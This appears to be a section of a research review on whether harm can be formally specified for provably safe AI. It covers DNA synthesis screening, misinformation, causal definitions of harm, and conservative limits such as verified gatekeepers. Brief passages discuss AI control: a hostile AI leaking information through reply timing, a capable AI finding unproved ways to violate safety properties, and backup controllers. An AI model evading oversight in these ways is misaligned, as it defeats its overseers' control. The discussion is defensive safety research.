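Andrew Dickson, a critic of proof-based approaches to AI safety, thinks precisely predicting how a new virus will affect a person is out of reach for the near future, because it would require a physical simulation of the virus and the entire human body over a period of years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of about two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make that possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. When Google scientists mapped roughly a millionth of a human brain, the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

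Dickson's argument assumes that precise prediction requires physical simulation. AlphaFold is a counterexample for proteins, since it learned patterns from known structures and does not simulate folding atom by atom. Nobody has shown that a similar shortcut exists for a whole infection, and there is little data to learn one from. But Dickson's conclusion holds only if no shortcut exists, and the size of the simulation does not prove that none does.

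Dickson also assumes that safety depends on precision. He or she mainly criticizes the claim that models can provide guarantees, and most of that criticism does not apply to rough estimates. Defenders of formal methods reply that a company could enforce a cautious limit on what it makes without predicting exactly what each sequence would do.

The argument understates the difficulty because a simulation of one body would not predict an epidemic, which also depends on how people differ in immunity and how often they meet. The argument is strong against any proof that arbitrary DNA is harmless, but much weaker against narrower predictions, such as whether a protein belongs to a known class of toxins.

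### Definitions of a sequence of concern

Companies that make DNA to order need a working definition of a "sequence of concern" before biologists settle these questions. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions available to them. Under the US health department's 2023 guidance, a sequence is of concern if its best match is to a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. The department also asks companies to add, as soon as practical, other sequences that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity. A 2024 White House framework uses the same definition and set October 2026 as the date for adding those sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, uses the term more broadly, for any sequence that someone could misuse to cause significant harm.

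The best-match rule is a form of classification that a computer can apply. But deciding what "contributes to pathogenicity" takes the kind of biological judgement that the 2010 committee could not reduce to a rule. Seltzer and colleagues find that the wording leaves much of this judgement to each company. A 2025 executive order called for a revised framework, but none had appeared when they wrote in spring 2026.

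Screening tools agree well on clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assembled 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long. About half came from disease-related genes and were unique to regulated organisms, and the rest came from organisms not known to cause disease. All six tools matched NIST's label on 923 fragments, or 92 percent. Each tool caught at least 95 percent of the sequences of concern, and a majority vote of the six was right every time. However, NIST had tried to include only unambiguous cases, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of DNA orders.

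Even so, many of the remaining disagreements came from definitions:

- One tool cleared a gene from the bacterium that causes tularaemia as "housekeeping", meaning that it supports ordinary metabolism. The database NIST used lists the gene as a virulence factor, and experiments have linked it to the bacterium's survival inside a host. Official guidance has never defined "housekeeping", and biologists use "virulence factor" in more than one sense.
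- A fragment of the mpox virus was unique as DNA, but it encoded a piece of protein that unregulated relatives also have. The guidance exempts sequences shared with unregulated organisms without specifying whether the comparison concerns DNA or protein.
- One catalogue of species leaves certain bacteria unclassified, while another assigns them to a regulated species. A match to those bacteria therefore counts as harmless under one catalogue and as a concern under the other.

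Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, ran a much larger comparison and did not restrict it to clear cases. They collected about 1.1 million sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, their unregulated relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. Four screening systems judged each sequence, and each system could flag it, clear it or treat a flag as optional. The researchers then combined the verdicts by fixed rules:

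| Combined result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Flag | At least one system flags the sequence and none clears it |
| No flag | At least two systems clear it and none flags it |
| Disputed | At least one system flags it and at least one clears it |
| Optional | No system flags it and at most one clears it |

The first two results count as agreement, which the systems reached on 80.5 percent of sequences. This measure is generous, because one flag and three undecided verdicts count as agreement. Verdicts conflicted on 4.4 percent of sequences, and the remaining 15 percent or so were optional. Among sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins themselves, agreement fell to 52.8 percent. Most of the shortfall came from optional cases, especially fungal genes that biologists understand too poorly to assess. The systems' verdicts on these genes were more often undecided than contradictory.

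Synthesis companies, tool developers, policymakers and scientists formed the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium to settle disputes. Its members write a rubric that classes a sequence as "flag", "no flag" or, where no rule yet applies, "undefined". Any member can propose a change supported by scientific literature, and the others vote once they have resolved any serious technical objections. The first version took 11 months and covers viruses that could cause human pandemics, controlled toxins and several kinds of low-risk gene.

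The rubric reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 percent for controlled viruses but by only 10.7 percent overall, which implies a drop from roughly 48,000 to 43,000. The optional category shrank by 0.3 percent. People can settle a disagreement about a rule much faster than they can find out what a poorly understood gene does.

The developers of the four systems belong to the consortium and updated their systems to match its decisions. Growing agreement among the systems therefore shows that the developers have adopted a common rule, which is useful for regulators who want to test and certify companies, but it is not independent evidence that the rule identifies dangerous sequences. Alexanian and colleagues caution that agreement does not make a risk assessment correct.

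Palya and Nelson, writing in the same month, say that the field still lacks a workable definition. Given the rubric, this seems too pessimistic for pandemic viruses and controlled toxins. It is fair for most bacteria and fungi, which the consortium has not yet fully covered, and for sequences that resemble nothing on any list.

Palya and Nelson would replace the single yes-or-no flag with weighted attributes. These would include what a sequence does, whether a pathogen needs it to cause disease, how strong the evidence is and whether someone could turn it into a weapon. A housekeeping gene from a dangerous bacterium would score low despite its origin. But a company must still decide whether to investigate an order, so someone has to choose weights and a threshold that biology alone does not determine.

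### Screening by function

*Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that screening should look for harmful functions, regardless of what the sequence resembles. It calls for tools that predict a protein's molecular properties and flag those that indicate a "function of concern", meaning one that contributes substantially to toxicity or disease.

Abel and colleagues pose a narrower problem than the prediction that the 2010 committee ruled out. A screener only has to decide whether it can confidently exclude each harmful function on a list, not work out everything a protein does. If it can't exclude one, either because the function looks likely or because the evidence is thin, the order goes to a person for review instead of being approved automatically.

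Abel and colleagues base their case that this is feasible on how rare working proteins are. A chain of 75 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ may work. They argue that the physical and chemical constraints behind this rarity also create patterns that a model can learn.

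They would begin with protein toxins, because scientists understand relatively well how a toxin's structure produces its effect. Functions that depend heavily on the host would come later. This order follows the committee's ranking of difficulty, from single proteins to interactions between organisms. Early screening would therefore be limited, since a tool that recognises toxins does not predict whether a virus will spread.

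False alarms could accumulate if each function needs its own model. Suppose 100 independent models each wrongly flag one harmless order in a thousand. Together they would flag about 9.5 percent of harmless orders (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Abel and colleagues suggest that models covering several properties at once may eventually scale better.

Screening by function also needs a definition, because it replaces the dispute over which organisms to list with one over which functions to flag. At least six databases or vocabularies already describe harmful biological functions, but experts have not agreed which functions, alone or in combination, justify a flag.

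### How sequence lists differ from software catalogues

The consortium took its idea of "rough consensus" from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and modelled its proposal forms on those of the Python programming language. The results resemble the software security catalogues. A pathogen list omits agents that nobody has encountered, as CVE omits unreported flaws. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium also occur in harmless ones, much as behaviour listed in ATT&CK can be legitimate. The weighted attributes that Palya and Nelson propose would work much like a CVSS score.

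An engineer can often confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, but biologists rely on past outbreaks and on experiments with cells or animals to confirm that a gene contributes to human disease. The National Research Council committee noted that many Select Agents have no substitute host, and that the only suitable host for a human pathogen may be a human.

Security testers can also work without a catalogue, because recovering a secret string proves a breach even if nobody has listed the flaw. A synthesis company has no such test, because any harm would happen long after the order and somewhere else. For most sequences, the list or rubric serves as the working definition of harm, and an error in it may go unnoticed.

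Publication also carries different risks in the two fields. CVE is open to everyone, partly because users who know about a flaw can install a fix. No comparable fix exists for human susceptibility to a pathogen, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences could help someone who wanted to misuse it. The consortium therefore licenses its test collection only to qualified organisations, so other researchers cannot freely check how it classified the disputed cases.

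## The case that societal harm has no agreed definition

People disagree about which societal outcomes are harmful. Biologists disagree about which sequences could start an epidemic, but they agree that an epidemic is bad. Suppose an AI system changes a million people's minds about immigration, replaces most of a country's translators, or gives a government closer control over its officials. Some people will call the change a harm, others will call it progress or ordinary politics, and even a perfect forecast of the outcome would not settle the disagreement.

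### Misinformation that is true

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can simulate a whole human body, and he thinks misinformation looks even harder to model than dangerous DNA. To prove that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone, a developer has to know what the recipient will do with it. The recipient might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Each choice reaches different people with different beliefs, so the developer cannot tell whose minds to include in the world model.

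Misinformation is hard to specify formally. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and Dickson asks whether it then counts as misinformation or as fact. A rule against false content would allow the photograph, but a rule against anything that could mislead would forbid nearly all photographs, because almost any picture can be given a misleading caption.

During the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines, the *Chicago Tribune* accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a vaccine and that federal health officials were investigating. Readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook posts like this reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on their research, more than 50 million Facebook users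 saw the article, and it received over six times as many views as all the posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation combined. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the impact of the flagged posts.

A perfect detector of false statements would therefore have missed most of the effect. It is also not obvious that a specification should forbid the article, because the public has an interest in knowing about a death that officials are investigating.

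### Four obstacles

Societal harm is hard to specify because people dispute the values involved, some effects appear only in aggregate, others take years to appear, and nobody can observe how the same society would have developed without the AI system.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied the dispute over values by asking 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0, completely benign, to 100, as harmful as possible. Ratings varied most for requests of middling to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases. Requests involving immediate, tangible dangers tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm. Participants who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings on average, and those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. But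 these personal traits alone explained only about 2 percent of the variation, compared with 27 percent for the content of the requests. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so their results are better evidence of where people disagree than of how often.

Sometimes the person supposedly harmed doesn't think anything is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. The paper suggests that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's interests, or that people may really want to defer to an AI system. Anyone writing a formal specification of harm would have to choose between these explanations.

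The vaccine article illustrates an effect that appears only in aggregate. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the misleading but unflagged content was less persuasive than flagged misinformation but had a larger total effect because far more people saw it. An automatic check that judges one post at a time cannot detect that total effect, whereas a single pair of runs can show that a computer program violates non-interference.

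Another problem is that people may discover a harm long after it begins. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, gives the example of bias in an algorithm that people discover years after it goes into use, when it has already influenced the decisions that a specification was meant to protect. The categories of harm can also change over time. If designers later add "emotional harm" to a robot's rules, a robot that obeyed every original rule may turn out to have caused harm.

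Even careful estimates of societal harm cannot be checked against what would have happened otherwise. Allen, Watts and Rand calculated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen vaccine-sceptical content. Nobody can confirm the figure by repeating the vaccine rollout without those posts. Experiments on volunteers do not solve this problem, because researchers cannot rerun a national election or a labour market the way a security tester reruns a copied system.

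Biology also has long delays and experiments that nobody may run, but it mostly escapes the dispute over values.

### A causal theory of harm

Some researchers have tried to define harm in general, so that a computer could apply one formula to any case. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on the others. It adds a utility for each outcome, which measures how good the outcome is for the person concerned, and a default utility, which is roughly what that person is entitled to expect.

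Suppose somebody takes action x and outcome o follows. Let u(o) be the utility of that outcome and d the default utility. The action harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. On the simplest test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it, but this test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple test the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow an analyst to hold other facts at their actual values, including the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.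 With that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

For the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use the formula

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

with the alternative that makes the result largest. They apply it to a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and diners customarily leave 20 percent, so d = 0.2. A customer who has only $5 and leaves all of it does no harm, because no available action would have given the waiter more. If the same customer leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A customer who has $30 and leaves nothing does harm of 0.2. In a country where nobody expects a tip, d = 0 and that last customer does no harm at all, although the causes and the payments are identical.

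Suppose an employer replaces a translator with an AI system, and the translator's utility is 0.8 with the job and 0.5 without it. If translators are entitled to expect continued work, the default is 0.8 and the harm is 0.3. If they are entitled only to what the market offers, the default is 0.5 and the harm is zero. No custom sets the default for a new technology as it does for tips, so two economists could agree on every fact about wages and unemployment and still calculate different amounts of harm.

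Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility a strength because it shows exactly where two people disagree, which is useful in an argument, but a verifier needs a single number.

### Where formal theories disagree

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm using a default action instead of a default utility. It measures how much better off a person would have been, on average, if the default action had been taken instead. The main example concerns two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

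| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, compared with every alternative | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. By that measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because it kills no one who would have lived without treatment. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 percent. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20 percent who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16 percent. These calculations assume that a patient's responses to the different options are independent.

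The two groups agree about which treatment is worse but object to each other's baselines. Beckers and colleagues point out that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats no one does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that under the rival definition, too many people count as having caused harm, including an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, even if one enemy sharpshooter or another would have killed the soldier whatever the officer did.

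A clinical trial cannot determine these percentages, because no patient both receives a treatment and goes without it, but it can provide an upper limit. The share of patients harmed cannot exceed the share who would survive untreated (50 percent) or the share who die after treatment (20 percent). The limit is therefore 20 percent for both treatments. This limit does not understate the harm from either treatment, but it cannot be used to distinguish them.

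Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing options in pairs can also produce a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A regulator who approved each switch because it helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which never produces a circle but requires somebody to put a number on every outcome.

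### The inputs that society does not supply

Measuring harm to a whole population requires further inputs. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total is 1,000 whoever they are, but many people would object more strongly if all the victims came from one poor community. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a list of groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, a threshold β and a penalty α. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β, the total rises by α.

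If the 1,000 victims make up a listed group, its average harm is 1, compared with 0.01 for the population. With β = 0.5, the total becomes 1,000 + α. If the same harm fell on people at random, the total would most likely stay at 1,000.

For a chatbot that discusses an election, somebody would have to supply all of the following:

| Input | What it would describe | Why it is missing |
|---|---|---|
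| Causal model, with probabilities | How replies change beliefs and votes | Nobody can observe the same election without the chatbot |
| Each person's utility | How good each result is for each voter | Voters want opposite results and share no scale |
| Each person's default | What voters are entitled to expect, such as ordinary campaigning or balanced information | Each choice gives a different amount of harm |
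| Listed groups and β | Whom the chatbot must not mislead disproportionately, and by how much | The law protects some groups, and the rest is a political choice |
| α | How much unfairness counts against total harm | No experiment can reveal the right value |
| Weights for small probabilities | How seriously to take unlikely outcomes | People tend to ignore familiar risks and exaggerate new ones |

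*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves safety theorems about an AI system that makes predictions, but the designer must specify the harmful event. The theorems also assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, which may be false when people need the information.

### The argument that complete specification is impossible

Young argues that no specification of harm can be complete, because the truth about what is harmful lies outside the system that describes it.

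Let O be the true classification of a situation as harmful or harmless, and let S be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

I(O; S) < H(O).

The proof sketch reasons that O is external and so contains information that S lacks, whereas a complete specification would contain all of it.

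The argument that a specification cannot fully determine what counts as harm, because harm is external to it, assumes its conclusion. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook, the coin is external to the notebook, yet the notebook removes the full one bit of uncertainty about the toss. The mutual information between a specification and a classification can never exceed the classification's entropy, and it equals that entropy exactly when the specification determines the classification. The fact that harm is external does not settle whether any specification of harm can do that.

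If the argument worked, it would apply to cyber harm as well. The permissions on a payroll file don't capture the company's reasons for keeping it private or the damage a leak might do to employees. The argument would not apply to a breach, because engineers define a breach as a violation of the access rule, with no reference to anything outside it. Legislators can define offences in the same way. Within every field, the theorem would therefore separate the definitions people stipulate from the harms that occur in the world.

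The fields differ more in how much protection a stipulated rule gives. A proof that outsiders cannot read the payroll file covers every route in the model, including routes nobody has thought of. But a rule against false posts would have missed the vaccine article.

Young's framework also assumes that each situation has one true classification, which people who disagree about values may not accept. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label examples, but such disagreement is not the same as uncertainty about a single right answer.

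Another of Young's measures, "semantic entropy", suits the problem better. It describes how widely people's interpretations of a word vary. If a share pₘ of people interpret "harm" in sense m, the semantic entropy is −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ. It is zero if everyone means the same thing, about 0.47 bits if people split 90 to 10 between two meanings, and 1 bit if they split evenly. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones, and semantic entropy would give researchers a way to measure the contrast between fields. But Young concedes that the semantic entropy of a particular concept is still hard to determine.

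### Harms that law or statistics has made checkable

Some societal harms, such as fraud, can be defined. In common-law countries, a person who sues for fraud generally has to show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, intended the victim to rely on it, and caused a loss when the victim did. Each case concerns particular statements and particular victims, so a court does not have to add up small effects across a population. A judge or jury still has to decide what the defendant knew and why the victim acted, so the definition cannot be checked automatically. The definition also excludes the vaccine article, which made no false statement.

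Statisticians have defined discrimination more precisely. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) analysed 791 measures from research on AI ethics and recorded whether each came with an explicit criterion. One such criterion is demographic parity, which requires an algorithm to give favourable predictions at the same rate to every group. If hiring software accepts 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. US agency guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, so a computer could flag this result without human judgement.

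People still had to choose the 80 percent threshold. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that whoever designs a measure must justify the point at which a difference becomes serious enough to matter, and that this point depends on the context. The ratio is also a proxy, because it shows that the software treats groups differently but not whether any rejected woman would have got the job under a fair procedure.

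Counterfactual fairness, which Richens and colleagues discuss alongside their own theory, addresses that gap by requiring an algorithm's prediction for a person to have the same probabilities as it would if that person's race or sex had been different. The rule closely resembles non-interference, with the protected trait in place of the secret input. Changing the "sex" field on a job application is as easy as changing a secret input, but a person of another sex might also have had different schooling, jobs and references. Applying the rule in full therefore requires a causal model of how society treats men and women, which is much harder to obtain than a model of a program.

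Election rules can be exact where they concern procedures. Anyone can compare a stated polling date with the official one, or a donation with the legal limit. Some US states, including Colorado, also use risk-limiting audits, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result and keep sampling until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5 percent, an audit has at most a 5 percent chance of leaving a wrong result uncorrected, if the paper ballots are trustworthy. This is a proved bound on a societal harm, but it covers only errors in counting votes, not whether anyone misled the voters.

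## Conservative limits in place of a definition of harm

Advocates of formal guarantees reply that a proof of safety needs only a boundary that keeps every harmful case out, not an exact account of harm. A bridge with a ten-tonne limit might well hold a twelve-tonne lorry. Its engineers don't have to find the exact weight that would bring it down, as long as they can show that this weight is more than ten tonnes.

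Let H be the set of harmful cases and B the set that a rule forbids. An exact definition of harm requires B = H. A conservative limit requires only that B contain all of H, so B may also include harmless cases. Forbidding everything would meet this requirement, so a useful limit must also leave many harmless cases outside B. One way to set such a limit is to forbid a step that every route to the harm must include.

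### Entry into human cells

Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a reply to critics including Andrew Dickson, she proposes checking whether a virus can enter human cells. She agrees that nobody could predict how many times an infected person will cough, because that would take impossible amounts of measurement and computation. But a virus has to enter a cell to infect anyone, so biologists could pair every protein that its genome encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Ammann argues that if no viral protein can bring about entry, the virus cannot infect a human.

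If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000 kinds of protein, there are 90,000 pairs to model. Modeling each pair takes far less computation than the whole-body simulation that Dickson thinks a prediction requires. Ammann admits that the rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so they depend on the step that the rule forbids.

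The rule does not cover every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell's surface, and herpes simplex uses several of its proteins together. Biologists could add sugars and combinations of proteins to the check, but checking two viral proteins at a time would raise the number of cases from 90,000 to about 1.3 million. They would also have to allow for mutation, since a virus that cannot enter human cells might need only a small change to do so. A genome of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ by a single letter.

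Other harms do not depend on a virus entering a cell by itself. Cholera bacteria, for example, stay in the gut and release a toxin. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, in which case the sequence would need no entry protein. Each of these routes needs a separate rule, so the rules miss any route that nobody has thought of. A security engineer who forbids outsiders from reading a file avoids this problem because the rule covers every way of reaching that outcome.

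The calculations would also need proved error bounds. A model that predicts whether two proteins bind usually gives a score, which may be wrong. To keep the limit sound, biologists would have to treat every uncertain pair as dangerous, so a less accurate model would lead them to forbid more harmless sequences.

Ammann recognises that a ban on everything that binds to human cells would be too broad, and sketches a larger system to narrow it. Scientists would tag DNA fragments that might help something enter a cell, then look for an antibody to neutralise each resulting protein. Synthesis companies would refuse a fragment only if no antibody could work. Clinics would be ready to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would check environmental samples for the tagged sequences. Ammann says this system is too hard to build with current capabilities and offers it as an illustration.

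The larger system would permit more useful research, but it would no longer guarantee that a permitted sequence cannot infect anyone. Safety would depend on whether the antibodies work in patients and reach them faster than the disease does. Proving safety would require a model of hospitals and epidemics, which the rule about cell entry made unnecessary.

### A machine with an approved list

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They propose requiring a proof at every stage. An AI system for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety. Secure hardware, which they call a "provable contract", would check the proof before letting the machine act.

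In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds took this as a demand to prove that DNA is harmless, and said that meeting it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Steve Omohundro later replied that he and Max Tegmark never proposed an automatic way to decide which sequences are safe. They assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would write a list of approved sequences, and the machine would only have to prevent a rogue AI system from producing anything else. The 2023 phrase "provably safe for humans" supports the broader reading, but the narrower proposal is much easier to defend.

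If A is the approved list and out(x) is the sequence that the machine makes in response to request x, the specification is

out(x) ∈ A for every x.

A computer can compare two strings of letters exactly, so this rule is as precise as a file permission. The methods that produced verified flight software in HACMS could plausibly be used to prove that the machine's control program follows the rule.

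The hardware is more difficult, because an attacker might open the machine and bypass the program. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. If the sensors detected tampering, the machine would erase its cryptographic keys or destroy dangerous material inside it. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger these defences on purpose to disable the machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need reason to trust the hardware.

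Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another advocate, suggested a simpler physical test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of Dalrymple's co-authors that the project would fail. For the co-author to win, advocates must produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it during 2027. About six months after making the bet, the co-author put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started. People discussing the terms also noticed that "pick" needs a definition, since it was unclear, for example, whether an unusual device that opened the lock without damaging it would count.

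Even a perfect proof that the machine makes only approved sequences would not show that those sequences are safe. If the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it and the proof would still hold. The board would face the same questions that divide experts over sequences of concern. But an approved list is more cautious than current screening about unfamiliar sequences. A screening tool may pass a new AI-generated sequence because it resembles nothing on the list of dangers, whereas the machine would not make it until the board had approved it. The machine would also reject the many harmless new sequences that researchers order until they were approved.

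The board would also have to consider combinations, because a customer could obtain approved fragments and join them in the laboratory. Ten fragments can be joined end to end in more than 3.6 million different orders. Ammann's scheme allows for this by analysing whatever someone could assemble from a fragment in the laboratory. An approved list would need similar protection. The board could approve only fragments that stay safe in every combination, or the machine could keep track of what each customer had already made.

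### What a limit costs

Suppose synthesis companies receive a million orders, ten of which are dangerous, and a conservative limit flags all ten along with 5 percent of the rest. The limit stops about 50,000 harmless orders, and only about one flagged order in 5,000 is dangerous. For one in 11 to be dangerous, the companies would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.01 percent without missing any of the ten.

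Refusing all the flagged orders would preserve the guarantee but turn away 50,000 legitimate customers. The companies could instead ask experts to review the orders. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 people's work for a year. That might be affordable, but the guarantee would then depend on the reviewers. If each dangerous order independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrongly released, the chance of at least one of the ten dangerous orders getting through would be about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

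The false alarms would also affect some researchers more than others. A rule against entering human cells would rarely trouble someone who studies plant enzymes, but it would stop much of the work on gene therapy. Software engineers also face rules that reject harmless programs, but they can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes the check and still does its job. A gene therapy that has to enter human cells cannot be redesigned to comply with the rule.

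### Whether useful limits exist

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one tool among several, but turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper that set out the framework of world model, specification and verifier. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, because its users still have to show that the world model matches reality. In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound limits can be feasible without being vacuous. A vacuous limit is so loose that it establishes nothing useful, such as a rule that can guarantee safety only by forbidding everything. Hatfield-Dodds challenges advocates to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on genetic engineering and biosecurity.

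The approved list partly answers this objection. It is sound with respect to the board's judgement, and it is not vacuous because it permits something, although it might be too restrictive for a research laboratory. The objection applies more strongly to the rule about cell entry, since nobody has shown that a version covering all the routes to infection would still permit much useful biology.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find that way. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. This reasoning applies to a computer that engineers have described completely, but a harmless DNA sequence may lack a safety proof because biologists have no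 adequate theory of it. Treating every such sequence as dangerous would produce the kind of limit that Hatfield-Dodds considers useless.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that anyone who truly had a guarantee would not need to monitor the system while it runs. This objection is weaker, because a guarantee holds only within its world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. Ammann proposes that a system switch to a more cautious mode when observations differ from the model's predictions. This helps only if people can still prevent the harm at that point.

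Ammann describes a design for industrial control that depends on this kind of recovery. An advanced AI system might run a power grid while a simpler, trusted controller serves as a backup. Before each step, a checker predicts whether the grid will remain in a state from which the backup can restore safe operation. If it won't, the backup takes over. The proof therefore has to cover only the next couple of steps and the backup's ability to recover, not everything the AI system might do. This design wouldn't work for the release of a biological virus, because no backup controller could recall it.

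### A limit for the human mind

One of Ammann's critics challenged her to write a sound limit for human psychology. The challenge was fair, because Ammann had included AI systems that can exploit people's psychology in the problem that guarantees should address.

A reader tried to answer with a limit on information. The idea builds on a safeguard described by Ammann, in which an AI system must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, which amounts to one bit of information. If people can safely receive fewer than N bits of hostile information, they could stop using the system before it has made N such choices.

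The reader conceded that nobody knows a good value for N. A thousand bits from a hostile system might do more damage in a minute than over a year, and the system could also send information through the timing of its replies. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a chatbot's reply of 300 letters uses about 300 bits. A headline as misleading as the one about the vaccinated doctor might need only 100, so a limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude nearly everything else a chatbot might write. Engineers might be able to prove that a channel carries no more than N bits, but whoever chose N would still have to make the judgement about psychology.

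Ammann considers guarantees of this kind best suited to fields with solid scientific understanding and little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not think they suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on individual human choices, unless those choices average out predictably. A grid operator, for example, can forecast total household demand without knowing what each household will do. These exclusions cover much of what people fear from AI-generated persuasion. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guarantees discuss only closed, well-understood fields when asked about feasibility, but cite the dangers of AI in general when asked why the work matters.

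### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with broader ambitions. In 2024 it planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for having powerful AI systems act only through a verified "gatekeeper". An early call for applications mentioned energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme was therefore not designed mainly to stop engineered pathogens or political manipulation.

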